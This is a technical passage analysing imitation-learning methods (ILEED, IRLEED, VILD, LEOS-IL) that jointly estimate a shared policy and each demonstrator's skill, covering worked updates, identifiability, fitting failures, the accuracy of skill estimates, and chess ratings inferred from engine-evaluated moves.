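$$w = \frac{\rho\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\rho\,\pi(a\mid s) + (1-\rho)/|A|}.$$

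With four actions, this gives:

| | Policy gives the action 70% | Policy gives the action 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Person with $\rho=0.9$ | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Person with $\rho=0.2$ | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The same number determines how strongly the action changes the policy. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters. The gradient of the log-likelihood of one action is

$$\nabla_\theta \log\!\Big(\rho\,\pi + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}\Big) = \frac{\rho\,\nabla_\theta \pi}{\rho\,\pi + (1-\rho)/|A|} = w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi,$$

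because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Behavioural cloning follows $\nabla_\theta\log\pi$ for every action alike, so ILEED's policy update is behavioural cloning with each action weighted by $w$. A surprising action still counts for 0.64 if it comes from a trusted person, which is how a good player can teach the policy something new. From a weak player it counts for almost nothing.

The skill has its own gradient,

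$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\rho}\log\!\Big(\rho\,\pi + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}\Big) = \frac{\pi - 1/|A|}{\rho\,\pi + (1-\rho)/|A|}.$$

An action raises a person's estimated skill if the policy gives it a higher probability than random choice would (25% with four actions), and lowers it otherwise.

### One update by hand

Suppose Jana and Kofi each face the same position twelve times and choose among four moves.

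| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kofi | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

We start by giving both a skill of 0.5 and using the pooled choices as the shared policy, so move 1 has probability 15/24, or 62.5%, and each of the others has 12.5%. One full update then has three steps:

1. Compute the weights. For move 1, $w = 0.3125/(0.3125+0.125) = 0.714$. For each of the others, $w = 0.0625/(0.0625+0.125) = 0.333$.
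2. Set each person's skill to the average weight of their actions. Jana gets $(9\times0.714+3\times0.333)/12 = 0.62$ and Kofi gets $(6\times0.714+6\times0.333)/12 = 0.52$.
3. Recompute the policy from weighted counts. Move 1 has $15\times0.714=10.7$ and each of the others has $3\times0.333=1$, so move 1 now has probability $10.7/13.7$, or 78%.

The data are now 5.6 times as likely as at the start. A second update gives skills of 0.71 and 0.51 and a policy that has an 83% chance of playing move 1. With further updates, the skills converge to about 0.81 and 0.40, and the chance of playing move 1 to about 87%. This is the expectation–maximisation procedure that Dawid and Skene used for medical observers, and no update can lower the likelihood.

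The procedure inferred that move 1 was good and that Jana was the better player, without being given either fact, by assuming that mistakes spread evenly over the moves. If that assumption is true, a preference for one move must come from the shared policy, so Jana's stronger preference indicates greater skill.

The same reasoning can identify the wrong player as skilled. In the earlier example of pooled data, a weak player supplied three quarters of the decisions, playing one bad move 70% of the time and each of the other three moves 10% of the time. The good player found the best move 94% of the time. If the shared policy always plays the best move, the good player's skill is 0.92 and the weak player's is 0. If it always plays the bad move, their skills are 0 and 0.6. After 100 decisions, the data are about 450 times as likely under the second explanation, which fits better whenever the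 weak player supplies more than about 71% of the data. So likelihood favours whoever is most predictable, weighted by how much data they supply, and this is the best player only if bad play is less consistent than good play.

### Adjusting everything at once

ILEED has the same objective as the hand-worked example, but it doesn't alternate between skills and policy. Beliaev and colleagues adjust everything together by gradient descent:

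1. Give the policy network, the network that describes states and the demonstrators' skill vectors random starting values.
2. For each recorded pair, compute the policy's probability for the action and the person's skill in that state, and combine them with the behaviour rule.
3. Take the negative logarithm of each result and average over the data.
4. Change all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and go back to step 2.

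Training on the grid-world tasks took 2,000 of these steps and used networks with four units in a hidden layer. The learning rate was ten times as high for the skill vectors as for the networks.

If actions are continuous and the shared policy is a single normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient with respect to the mean is $\rho_i\,(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. An action from a person with a skill of 0.25 therefore moves the policy a quarter as much as an expert's action at the same distance from the mean. The gradient also grows with that distance, so an extreme action has more influence than a moderate one. This differs from the version for finite lists of actions, where an action that looks wrong loses weight.

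IRLEED also uses gradient updates, and each demonstrator's precision determines how much they influence the shared reward. In their grid-world tests, however, Beliaev and Pedarsani alternated the updates, holding the skill parameters fixed until the reward converged and then updating them. They ran this cycle twice.

### Inferring the intended action

VILD's likelihood is much harder to compute. For every recorded action $u$, it sums over all the actions $a$ the person might have intended. It also has a normalising constant that covers every possible trajectory. Tangkaratt and colleagues replace both with approximations they can improve by training.

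They train a network $q(a\mid s,u,i)$ that takes the state $s$, the performed action $u$ and the person's identity $i$, and outputs a distribution over the action $a$ the person intended. Any such distribution gives a lower bound on the true log-probability, and the two are equal when the distribution is correct. So training $q$ to raise the bound also makes $q$ a better estimate of people's intentions.

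The normalising constant has a similar lower bound, which depends on a policy $\pi$. The log-likelihood subtracts this constant, so raising its bound lowers the total. That leads to a problem with a maximum outside and a minimum inside:

$$\max_{r,\,C,\,q}\ \min_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\text{data},\,q}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \tfrac12 (u_t-a_t)^\top C_i^{-1}(u_t-a_t) - \log q(a_t\mid s_t,u_t,i)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

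This leaves out one very small term. The first expectation is high when the actions the demonstrators seem to have intended have high reward and the actions they performed are close to them. The second is high when the policy earns a lot of reward and keeps its actions varied. Fitting the reward means raising it where the demonstrators meant to go and lowering it where the policy goes, while the policy keeps learning to earn more reward.

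The execution noise $C_i$ appears only in the term for the squared gap between performed and intended action. A larger variance always shrinks this term, so the best fit would make everyone's noise as large as possible. Tangkaratt and colleagues add a penalty of $\tfrac12\log|C_i|$ per time step to prevent this. With it, the best variance for each component of a person's action is almost exactly the average squared gap, as we would want.

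VILD repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what happens.
2. Improve the estimates of the intended actions.
3. Update each person's noise variances.
4. Update the reward.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning on the new reward.

Before the first round, Tangkaratt and colleagues train the intention network to return the performed action, so it initially treats every demonstrator's actions as intended. They also keep the reward within fixed bounds, because early in training the policy visits quite different states from the demonstrators, and an unbounded reward could diverge to plus infinity in one set of states and minus infinity in the other.

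The noise estimates also affect whose data VILD uses to train the reward. It draws each demonstrator with probability proportional to the sum of that demonstrator's estimated inverse variances. If VILD exactly estimated the constant noise of the ten simulated demonstrators described earlier, it would draw the best one 95% of the time.

Importance sampling normally cancels such a preference by giving frequently drawn people a lower weight and rarely drawn people a higher one. Tangkaratt and colleagues cap the weight at 1, so rarely drawn people are never weighted up to make up for being drawn less. If the skill estimates were exact, the best demonstrator would have about 66% of the total influence on the reward, the second-best 25%, and the seven worst about 2% combined. Without the sampling, each would have 10%. The sampling is meant to speed up training, but with the cap it also makes the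 reward depend heavily on the skill estimates.

### Predicting who produced the data

LEOS-IL fits the skills before it trains any policy. Pan and colleagues train a network to give each state–action pair an optimality score $x$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the pair came from the good policy. The network learns from which demonstrator produced each pair, because the pairs aren't labelled as good or bad.

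A fixed formula converts the score into a prediction of who produced the pair. If person $i$ supplied a share $\mu_i$ of the data and has mixture weight $\alpha_i$, then

$$P(i\mid s,a) = \frac{\mu_i\,\big[\alpha_i x + (1-\alpha_i)(1-x)\big]}{\sum_j \mu_j\,\big[\alpha_j x + (1-\alpha_j)(1-x)\big]}.$$

The earlier calculation for Carol and Dan was an example of this. A good pair came from Carol with probability 60%, and a bad pair with probability 20%. Scores between 0 and 1 give probabilities between 20% and 60%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the names. If the weights were 0.52 and 0.48, the predictions could only range from 48% to 52%, and the network would have to learn from tiny differences.

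The conversion comes from *Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets via Surrogate Set Classification* (2021), by Lu, Lei and colleagues. They proved that, with enough data, this kind of training leads to the same classifier as training on true labels. But the formula requires the right weights, which LEOS-IL has to estimate as it goes:

1. Give each person a random weight between 0.1 and 0.9.
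2. Train the scores to predict who produced each pair, using the current weights.
3. After every five passes through the data, set each person's weight to the share of their pairs that score above 0.5.
4. Continue for 50 or 100 passes, depending on the task.

Step 3 counts a score of 0.51 as a full point and a score of 0.49 as nothing. The hand-worked update used fractions instead. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would have counted every move 1 as good and given Kofi a skill of 0.5. If the shared policy always plays move 1, his true skill is only 0.33, because some of his random picks land on move 1 too. The cut-off does little harm when nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, as they probably are for two robot policies that move very differently. In chess, where good and bad players make many of the same obvious moves, the cut-off could bias the weights badly.

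The formula above is also a special case of one with a setting $\alpha'$, the share of good pairs the learner should expect in the task where it will use the scores. Pan and colleagues fix $\alpha'$ at 0.5. A pair that is equally typical of both policies gets a score of exactly $\alpha'$, so this setting determines which side of the cut-off the pair falls on. They tested other values on the four-legged Ant robot. With demonstrators whose weights ran from 0.1 to 0.9, any value from 0.3 to 0.8 classified over 99.9% of pairs correctly. With weights between 0.05 and 0.15, a setting of 0.4 labelled every pair bad, and at 0.6 accuracy fell to 20%.

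In the second stage, LEOS-IL trains a policy by reinforcement learning with $-\log(1-x)$ as the reward. The scoring network hasn't been trained on the learner's poor early behaviour, so Pan and colleagues keep training it with that behaviour labelled as bad. They also relabel the highest-scoring pairs in the recordings as good until the selection hardly changes. They set the share of pairs selected to the true share of good pairs, which a user with real recordings wouldn't know.

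High scores don't guarantee the right policy either. A learner might collect more reward by staying in a few high-scoring situations than by doing the whole task. Pan and colleagues prove that the best policy under the exact scores is the good policy, but only under a condition that rules this out.

### What the data leave undetermined

Even a perfect search cannot resolve the ambiguity in the earlier four-move example, where the data fixed the ratio of two people's skills but not the levels. With two actions, for instance, weights of 0.8 and 0.4 and a policy that always takes the first action fit the data exactly as well as weights of 1.0 and 0.5 and a policy that takes it 90% of the time. In both cases, the two people take the first action 90% and 70% of the time.

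Jana and Kofi's results have the same ambiguity. Their skills could be 1.0 and 0.5 with a policy that plays move 1 with probability 0.75, or 0.67 and 0.33 with a policy that always plays it. The updates stopped at 0.81 and 0.40 only because of their starting values.

Behaviour alone cannot determine both the rationality coefficients and the scale of the reward, because halving every reward and doubling every coefficient leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem for competing players, using a temperature that is the reciprocal of the coefficient. If researchers fix the temperature at half its true value, the recovered rewards are half their true size.

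*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) fixes the scale by convention. It fits rewards and the reliability of crowd workers who compare pairs of items. After each round, it rescales the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a root mean square of 1, then adjusts the workers' coefficients to compensate. This gives a single answer, but the workers' coefficients from one set of items still aren't comparable with those from another. A meaningful scale requires some known rewards, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a calibration reward function. If we know that one option is 2 points better than another and a worker picks it 88% of the time, the worker's coefficient is 1.

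### When a change of scale would show

If skill varies by state, the ambiguity can be worse, because each state could have its own scaling factor. Beliaev and colleagues' Lemma 3.4 gives conditions under which the data determine the policy. The lemma relies on states that share abilities, because an incorrect change of scale in one state then causes errors in another.

The paper's three-state example shows how this works. In state A, the two demonstrators take the first action 80% and 40% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other actions. On its own, this fits a policy that always takes the first action, with skills of 0.7 and 0.1. For the first demonstrator to have a skill of 0.7 in A, the first number in their ability vector would have to be 0.85 instead of 50. But skill in state B depends on the sum of the first and second numbers, and state C requires the second to be −1.79.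 The sum would then be −0.94, which gives a skill of 0.28, and the demonstrator would take the first action in B 24% of the time. They never take it there, so this explanation of A is false.

The lemma has several conditions:

- The learner knows the true vector for every state.
- Each state's vector is a weighted sum of the vectors of other states.
- No set of scaling factors, one per state, would keep everyone's skills consistent with those sums while changing the policy.
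- Everybody has some chance of visiting every state, and the true policy is among those the learner can represent.

The second condition is easy to meet with vectors of two numbers, because two vectors that point in different directions can be combined to make any other. The third condition becomes easier to meet with more demonstrators, because the same factors have to work for all of them. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because ILEED has to learn the state vectors from the same recordings and the lemma doesn't cover errors in them.

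It also gives no guarantee when each person's skill is the same in every state, as in most of Beliaev and colleagues' experiments. All the states then have the same vector, so one factor can rescale everyone's skill in all of them without inconsistency.

### Bad starting points

A gradient method can also stop at a poor solution when a better one exists. Beliaev and colleagues measured how much this affects ILEED by running it from different random starting points and keeping the run with the highest likelihood. They repeated this 100 times per task, each time with 1,000 new state–action pairs from ten simulated demonstrators. The table gives the chance that the chosen policy beat the average demonstrator, and then the chance that it beat the best one. Obstacles is a grid-world task with a large penalty for collisions.

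| | 1 restart | 5 restarts | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 94% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Lava | 79% / 63% | 99% / 87% | 100% / 95% |
| Obstacles | 37% / 11% | 77% / 31% | 84% / 29% |
| Unlock | 25% / 0% | 48% / 0% | 59% / 0% |

They concluded that likelihood is a good guide to the quality of the policy, and used 20 restarts in their other tests with constant skills in these grid worlds. The evidence for that conclusion is strong in Empty and Lava but weaker in Unlock. If every start had a 25% chance of beating the average demonstrator and the highest likelihood always identified a successful run, five starts would succeed 76% of the time and twenty almost always. The actual success rates were 48% and 59%. Either the run with the highest likelihood was often not the best one, or some datasets rarely led to a good policy from any start.

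They used no restarts for the robot arm, to keep the comparison with earlier published results fair. Pan and colleagues gave ILEED ten starts per run when they tested it. They argue that adjusting the policy, state vectors and skills together makes ILEED unstable, because changes to one can counteract changes to another. They may be right, but LEOS-IL also needs restarts, even though it alternates between adjusting its scores and its weights.

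### Collapsed and inverted scales

LEOS-IL sometimes ends up giving everybody nearly the same weight, and it is hard for the method to recover. When all the weights are equal, the conversion formula predicts the same mix of people for every pair, whatever its score, so the names provide no information for correcting the scores. Pan and colleagues therefore reject any run in which the variance of the estimated weights is below 0.0005 and start again from new random values.

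When the true weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the first run always passed the test. When they ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, passing took an average of 8.8 runs for Ant, 9.8 for the running robot HalfCheetah, 3.6 for Swimmer and 2.8 for Walker2d. The test can also reject a correct answer. Six demonstrators with weights spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.55 have a variance of about 0.0003, so the procedure would discard the correct weights and keep restarting until it found a more spread-out set.

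A fit can also come out with good and bad swapped, because the conversion formula gives exactly the same predictions if we replace every weight $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ and every score $x$ with $1-x$. In the wide-range test, the true weights were 0.10, 0.26, 0.42, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.90, so an inverted fit has the same six numbers in reverse order, and they look just as plausible as the true weights.

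Pan and colleagues show an expert five pairs and flip the whole scale if most of them are on the wrong side of the cut-off. In the low-skill Ant test, about 10% of pairs were on the wrong side even when the scale was the right way up. If the pairs are chosen at random, checking one would give the wrong answer about 10% of the time, and going by the majority of five would do so about 1% of the time.

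In the wide-range Ant test, policies earned an average of 5,434 points with one query and 6,085 with five. Over 99.9% of the scores were correct in both cases, so the difference in points probably comes from ordinary variation between runs. It is harder to find somebody who can answer the queries. A chess master can judge a move, but very few people could tell from one instant of a four-legged robot's joint movements whether they came from a good policy.

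ILEED can't invert in this way, because it models bad play as uniformly random moves, which cannot swap roles with the shared policy. But it doesn't protect against a weak player who supplies most of the data and keeps making the same bad move. An expert shown a few of the fitted policy's most probable moves would catch that mistake too.

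## How accurate the recovered skill estimates are

Skill estimates can be right about the order of people's skills (rank accuracy) or about their values (scale accuracy). Suppose three people have true mixture weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Estimates of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have perfect rank accuracy, although the first is three times too high. Estimates of 0.2, 0.66 and 0.64 are closer to the truth on average, but they rank the top two people in the wrong order.

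Which kind of accuracy matters depends on what the estimates are for. To pick the best demonstrator, we only need the correct ranking. To decide how heavily to weight each person's data, we need their relative skill, and to decide whether anyone in the group is good enough to copy, we need their actual skill level.

### Execution noise in simulated robots

Tangkaratt and colleagues compared VILD's noise estimates for ten simulated demonstrators with the known true values. The true standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 1.0, and half were 0.6 or higher. VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately, and its estimates were quite close to the true values except for the least skilled demonstrators. Tangkaratt and colleagues attribute this exception to how much poor demonstrations differ from one another, which makes their noise harder to estimate.

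There is also a simpler statistical reason to expect larger errors for the shakier demonstrators. An estimate of a standard deviation $\sigma$ from $n$ independent observations has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$. With 1,000 observations, that is 2.2% of the true value, or 0.0002 for the steadiest demonstrator and 0.022 for the shakiest. Even a method with the same relative accuracy for every demonstrator would therefore have larger absolute errors for the shakier ones.

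These errors do little harm when VILD uses the estimates to draw demonstrators in proportion to their inverse variances. If VILD estimated the worst demonstrator's noise as 0.5 instead of 1.0, that demonstrator's share of the draws would rise from 0.01% to 0.04%. Estimating the best demonstrator's noise as 0.02 instead of 0.01 would matter much more, cutting the best demonstrator's share from 95% to 82%.

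The test favoured accurate estimates because one demonstrator was almost perfect, which might not be true of a real group. VILD models the variance of a person's actions as the shared policy's variance plus the person's own, so moving the same amount of variance from every person to the shared policy leaves the likelihood of the actions unchanged. A person's variance can't fall below zero, so the steadiest person limits how much can be moved. In the test, that person's noise was 0.01, so the limit was tiny. But if the steadiest person had noise of 0.5, the estimated noise could be zero for that person and 0.87 for somebody whose true noise was 1.0. The estimates would still rank the demonstrators correctly, but they would overstate the group's skill.

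Tangkaratt and colleagues could not make the same comparison for their second set of data, in which the noise changed with time and with the size of the movement, because there was no single true value to compare each estimate with. They found that VILD still learned good policies from those data when it used the skill estimates to choose whose recordings to sample, and they suggest that the wrong noise model may therefore have had little effect on the estimates' accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the best and worst demonstrators differed so much that even rough estimates would have been enough to pick out the right recordings.

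### Mixture weights in a grid world

Beliaev and colleagues tested how well ILEED's estimates ranked simulated demonstrators by skill in the Obstacles grid world. They created two groups with the same average skill. The true mixture weights ran from 0.05 to 0.95 in one group and from 0.15 to 0.85 in the other. The ranking loss was 0.00 for the group with the wider range and 0.27 for the other.

If the loss has its usual meaning, it is the share of demonstrator pairs that the estimates put in the wrong order, and guessing would give 0.5. For a group of ten, the size used in the other constant-skill tests in this grid world, a loss of 0.27 would mean that about 12 of the 45 pairs were in the wrong order.

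That is a surprisingly large change for a range only slightly narrower. As a rough check, suppose that ten people have evenly spaced weights and each make 100 decisions among three actions, and that the learner is given the right action. Sampling error would then reverse about 5% of the pairs in the narrower group and 3% in the wider one. A failed fit seems a more likely cause of the 0.27, because if the shared policy is wrong, how closely someone follows it is a poor guide to their skill. In a separate test of restarts in Obstacles, ILEED's chosen policy was no better than the average demonstrator in 16% of trials, even after 20 restarts.

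The ranking loss does not measure how accurate the scale of the estimates is, and Beliaev and colleagues do not report comparing the estimated values with the true ones. Their theory gives a reason to doubt that the scale is accurate, because when skills are constant, the data determine only the ratios between people's weights.

### Five groups of chess players

The ILEED experiment on chess is the only one of these tests to use human skill. Beliaev and colleagues started from about 10 million online games played in 2019 by people rated between 1,000 and 2,000, and kept the positions that contained only kings and pawns. They divided the data into five groups by rating, with the bottom 20% of players in the first group, and treated each group as one demonstrator. They did not use the ratings when fitting the model.

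| Rating group | Estimated skill |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.9207 |
| Second | 0.9274 |
| Third | 0.9298 |
| Fourth | 0.9328 |
| Highest fifth | 0.9329 |

The estimates put the groups in the correct order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the top two groups are nearly tied, at 0.9328 and 0.9329. Separating them by two standard errors would take about 50 million decisions from each group, even if we could see which moves came from the shared policy and which were random. The data can't contain that many, because most games never reach an ending with only kings and pawns. If we ignore the order of the top two, the probability of getting this result by chance is one in 60, which is still fairly good evidence that the estimates follow rating.

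This doesn't show that ILEED can rank individual players, because each "demonstrator" was a fifth of all the players. Under the same ideal conditions, we would need about 3,600 decisions per player to separate a typical player in the lowest fifth from a typical player in the highest by two standard errors. Separating two players from neighbouring fifths would take many more.

Beliaev and colleagues say that the increasing order is the main finding, and that a few percentage points of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in rating. The values are hard to interpret. A skill of 0.92 means that a group follows the fitted shared policy 92% of the time, but that policy played badly, losing an average of 3.27 pawns per move according to a chess engine. A player who always found the best move would often depart from the policy and could get a lower score than someone who shared its mistakes.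 The estimates probably rise with rating because stronger players' moves are easier to predict from the position. This makes the estimates useful for ranking the groups, but they don't measure how close anyone is to good chess.

### When the true weights are close together

Pan and colleagues' comparison for LEOS-IL is the most detailed. Each of the six simulated demonstrators supplied 5,000 state–action pairs. The share of good pairs ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 in the wide test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the narrow one. The researchers averaged the estimates over five random seeds.

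In the wide test, the estimates were almost exact. The mean error was about 0.0003 for the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d, 0.00002 for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and 0.004 for a one-legged robot called Hopper. In the narrow test, they were all too high:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| Swimmer | 0.077 | 0.100 | 0.118 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
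| HalfCheetah | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.167 | 0.190 |
| Ant | 0.148 | 0.170 | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Hopper | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.195 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.257 |
| Walker2d | 0.179 | 0.206 | 0.219 | 0.248 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

In all five tasks, the average estimates are in the right order, and the gaps between them are close to the true 0.02. However, the estimates are too high by 0.03 to 0.13. Because the error is roughly the same for every demonstrator in a task, the ratios between demonstrators come out too small. The best Ant demonstrator supplied three times as many good pairs as the worst, but the estimated ratio is only 1.7. Weighting the data by these estimates would give the weakest demonstrators far too much influence.

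Bad pairs that the network labelled as good account for the whole shift. If the network finds every good pair and also accepts a fraction $f$ of the bad ones, a person with true weight $\alpha$ gets an estimate of

$$\hat\alpha = \alpha + (1-\alpha) f.$$

For Ant, the network accepted about 2,900 of the 27,000 bad pairs, so $f$ was 10.7%. It missed only two or three of the 3,000 good ones. With an average true weight of 0.10, the formula gives an average estimate of 0.197, which matches the table.

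By the same formula, the error is larger for demonstrators with low weights, because they have more bad pairs to mislabel. Accepting one bad pair in ten raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.19 when 90% of the data is bad, but only from 0.90 to 0.91 when 10% is bad.

The formula also predicts that the estimates will be slightly closer together than the true weights, since $1-\alpha$ is smaller for better demonstrators. For Ant, the gap between the best and worst should have shrunk from 0.100 to 0.089, but it only shrank to 0.098. The network therefore accepted bad pairs more often when they came from better demonstrators (about 11.3% for the best and 10.3% for the worst). The estimates for the other four tasks imply the same pattern. This is probably because the network learns to predict who produced each pair, so it can memorise some of a good demonstrator's bad pairs and score them highly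 because of their source.

The narrow test is hard because a demonstrator's identity provides little information about whether a pair is good or bad. In the wide test, a good pair comes from the best demonstrator with probability 30% and from the worst with probability 3%, and these probabilities are reversed for a bad pair. In the narrow test, the probabilities are 25% and 8% for a good pair, but 16% and 18% for a bad pair. Nine tenths of the pairs are bad, and the network has to learn what bad behaviour looks like from the small difference between 16% and 18%.

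An expert could correct the level without grading each person. If the expert judged 200 randomly chosen pairs and 10% were good, we would know the group's average weight with a standard error of about 0.02. We could then calculate $f$ from the formula and adjust everyone's estimate. Pan and colleagues have an expert check five pairs, which is enough to tell whether the scale is reversed but not to measure an error of this size.

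### Adding more demonstrators

Pan and colleagues repeated the Ant tests with groups of two, four, six and eight demonstrators, each of whom again supplied 5,000 pairs. The table gives the mean error.

| Demonstrators | Weights from 0.10 to 0.90 | Weights from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00096 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.00027 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.00025 | 0.023 |

In the wide test, the error fell steadily as demonstrators were added. Pan and colleagues conclude that the error in the narrow test increases with fewer demonstrators, which is true overall, but six demonstrators gave worse estimates than four. The data also grew with the number of demonstrators, from 10,000 pairs to 40,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more demonstrators from the benefit of more data.

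The result for six demonstrators may be unusual. In another experiment on the same Ant test, Pan and colleagues varied how many pairs an expert checked. These checks can only reverse the whole skill scale, so the runs otherwise repeat the same procedure. With five checks (the main result above), the network labelled 90.3% of the pairs correctly. With one, three, seven or nine checks, it labelled between 96.3% and 97.3% correctly, which implies that the estimated weights were too high by only 0.02 to 0.04.

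If we use an error of 0.03 for six demonstrators in the table, the narrow column also falls steadily. These batches differ by more than we would expect from the variation between seeds in the main batch, so something else may have differed between them. Either way, the level error in the narrow test is not very repeatable, and we can't safely treat either 0.10 or 0.03 as typical.

### Why the simulated tests are easy

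The skill estimates in the wide LEOS-IL test were nearly perfect partly because of how the researchers made the data. Every pair came from one of two policies, as the method assumes. The two policies also behaved so differently that the network could label more than 99.9% of the pairs correctly, after which estimating a person's skill only required counting their labeled pairs.

The true value in this test is also the exact share of good pairs in the recording. A real person's skill is how often they tend to follow the good policy, and a recording is only a sample of that. If a person follows the good policy half the time, the share of good pairs in 5,000 independent decisions varies with a standard deviation of 0.007, which is 26 times the mean error in the wide Ant test. So even if LEOS-IL labelled a real person's recording perfectly, its estimate of their skill would be much less accurate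 than its estimates in the test.

The VILD comparison and the ILEED ranking test were both easy because the demonstrators made exactly the kind of errors each model assumes. These tests show that the fitting procedures can recover the right parameters when the assumptions hold. That is useful to check because a joint fit can easily fail, and ILEED's ranking loss of 0.27 shows that it sometimes does even under these conditions. But the tests don't measure how accurate the estimates are for people, whose errors, such as braking late or bringing the queen out too early in chess, may not match the assumptions.

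In the darts experiments described earlier, JEEDS's error in estimating throwing noise was more than twice as large for the deceptive players, who violated its assumptions, as for players who matched them.

A harder test would use demonstrators who each made their own consistent mistakes, and would compare the estimates with a separate measure of skill, such as task scores. The robot-arm recordings could have provided a small test of this kind, because they came from two better, two okay and two worse operators. Beliaev and colleagues used them to evaluate policies but report no skill estimates for the six operators.

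### IRLEED's missing comparison

Beliaev and Pedarsani could have tested whether IRLEED recovers rationality coefficients, because they set the true values in their grid-world experiments. These covered 121 combinations of precision and accuracy, with five simulated demonstrators and 100 random seeds for each combination, or about 60,000 demonstrators in total. The true coefficients came from uniform distributions with a lower limit of 0 and upper limits between 0.4 and 5. The paper and its appendix compare the resulting policies and show a recovered reward, but they don't report the recovered coefficients, so the paper gives no evidence on whether IRLEED even ranks the demonstrators correctly.

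A good policy would not show that the precision coefficients are accurate, because the shared reward might improve while they remain wrong. IRLEED updated the coefficients in only two rounds in the grid world, so they may have stayed near their starting values. The private rewards could also have accounted for differences between demonstrators that came from precision.

Comparing the raw values of the five coefficients would not be fair either, because behaviour alone doesn't determine their scale. A suitable test would compare their order, or compare their values after rescaling the recovered reward to match the true one.

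### Rating chess players by their moves

Chess has an independent measure of individual skill, the Elo rating, which is calculated from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points, with a draw counting as half a point. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so the overall level of the ratings is arbitrary, as it is for many of the skill estimates above.

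In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth tried to measure playing strength from the moves alone. They had chess programs evaluate each position to a high depth and treated the evaluations as approximately correct. They then fitted formulas with two skill parameters, a sensitivity $s$ and a consistency $c$, to large sets of tournament games by players of different ratings.

One formula with these two parameters gives a move that is $\delta$ pawns worse than the best the probability

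$$p(\delta) = p_0^{\,\exp\left((\delta/s)^c\right)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability of the best move, chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $s$ means that the player notices smaller differences, and a larger $c$ means that large mistakes become rare more quickly. The table shows three players in a position with three legal moves.

| | Best move | 0.1 pawns worse | 1 pawn worse |
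|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0.1$, $c=0.5$ | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.007% |
| $s=0.1$, $c=0.4$ | 66.4% | 32.9% | 0.65% |
| $s=0.2$, $c=0.5$ | 61.6% | 37.4% | 1.06% |

The first two players are almost equally good at choosing between close moves, but the second blunders about 90 times as often. A single rationality coefficient couldn't describe this difference, because it sets the rates of both kinds of error together.

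The two parameters still have to become one rating. Averaging each player's actual errors would be unfair, because some players reach harder positions than others. Instead, we can calculate the average error that a player's fitted parameters imply on one fixed set of positions, so that everybody in effect sits the same exam. Fits to games from 2006 to 2009, with positions mainly from world championship events as the exam, give these values:

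| Elo rating | 2200 | 2300 | 2400 | 2500 | 2600 | 2700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error per move, roughly in pawns | 0.0883 | 0.0843 | 0.0749 | 0.0689 | 0.0624 | 0.0572 |

The errors fall at every step, and a straight line through the six data points gives each rating to within about 30 rating points. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* likewise reports that its statistical results correspond smoothly to Elo ratings at multiples of 100.

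This is much stronger evidence than the five ILEED groups provide, because it places groups of players on a scale with a known meaning. But some of the agreement is built in, since the researchers used Elo ratings to calibrate the conversion. The order and even spacing are more informative than the match in level. The table describes groups of players with similar ratings, and individual players will scatter around the line.

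The line is also steep, so a difference of 0.001 pawns per move corresponds to about 15 rating points. If a player's losses on single moves had a standard deviation of 0.1 pawns, an average over 400 moves would have a standard error of 0.005 pawns, or about 75 rating points.

Since the engine's standard doesn't depend on who else is playing, the method can also show whether the Elo scale has drifted. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* finds little or no inflation over time, so a given rating has meant about the same quality of play in different years. Regan, Macieja and Haworth reach the same conclusion in several ways in *Understanding distributions of chess performances*. For example, they plot players' average error against the strength category of tournaments over time, and show that the number of strong players fits a simple growth curve without any inflation. VILD, ILEED and LEOS-IL have no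 independent standard, so they can't distinguish improvement across a whole group from a change in the fitted policy.

Engine-based ratings and Elo ratings also measure slightly different things. An engine's evaluation assumes strong replies, so it marks down a risky move that sets a trap, even if most human opponents would fall into it. The same move raises a player's Elo rating whenever it leads to a win.

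These studies show that recorded moves contain enough information about skill to produce estimates that agree closely with a measure based on results. They don't show that an imitation learner could extract that information without the engine. ILEED has to estimate the good policy from the same games, and in its chess experiment it learned a poor one.

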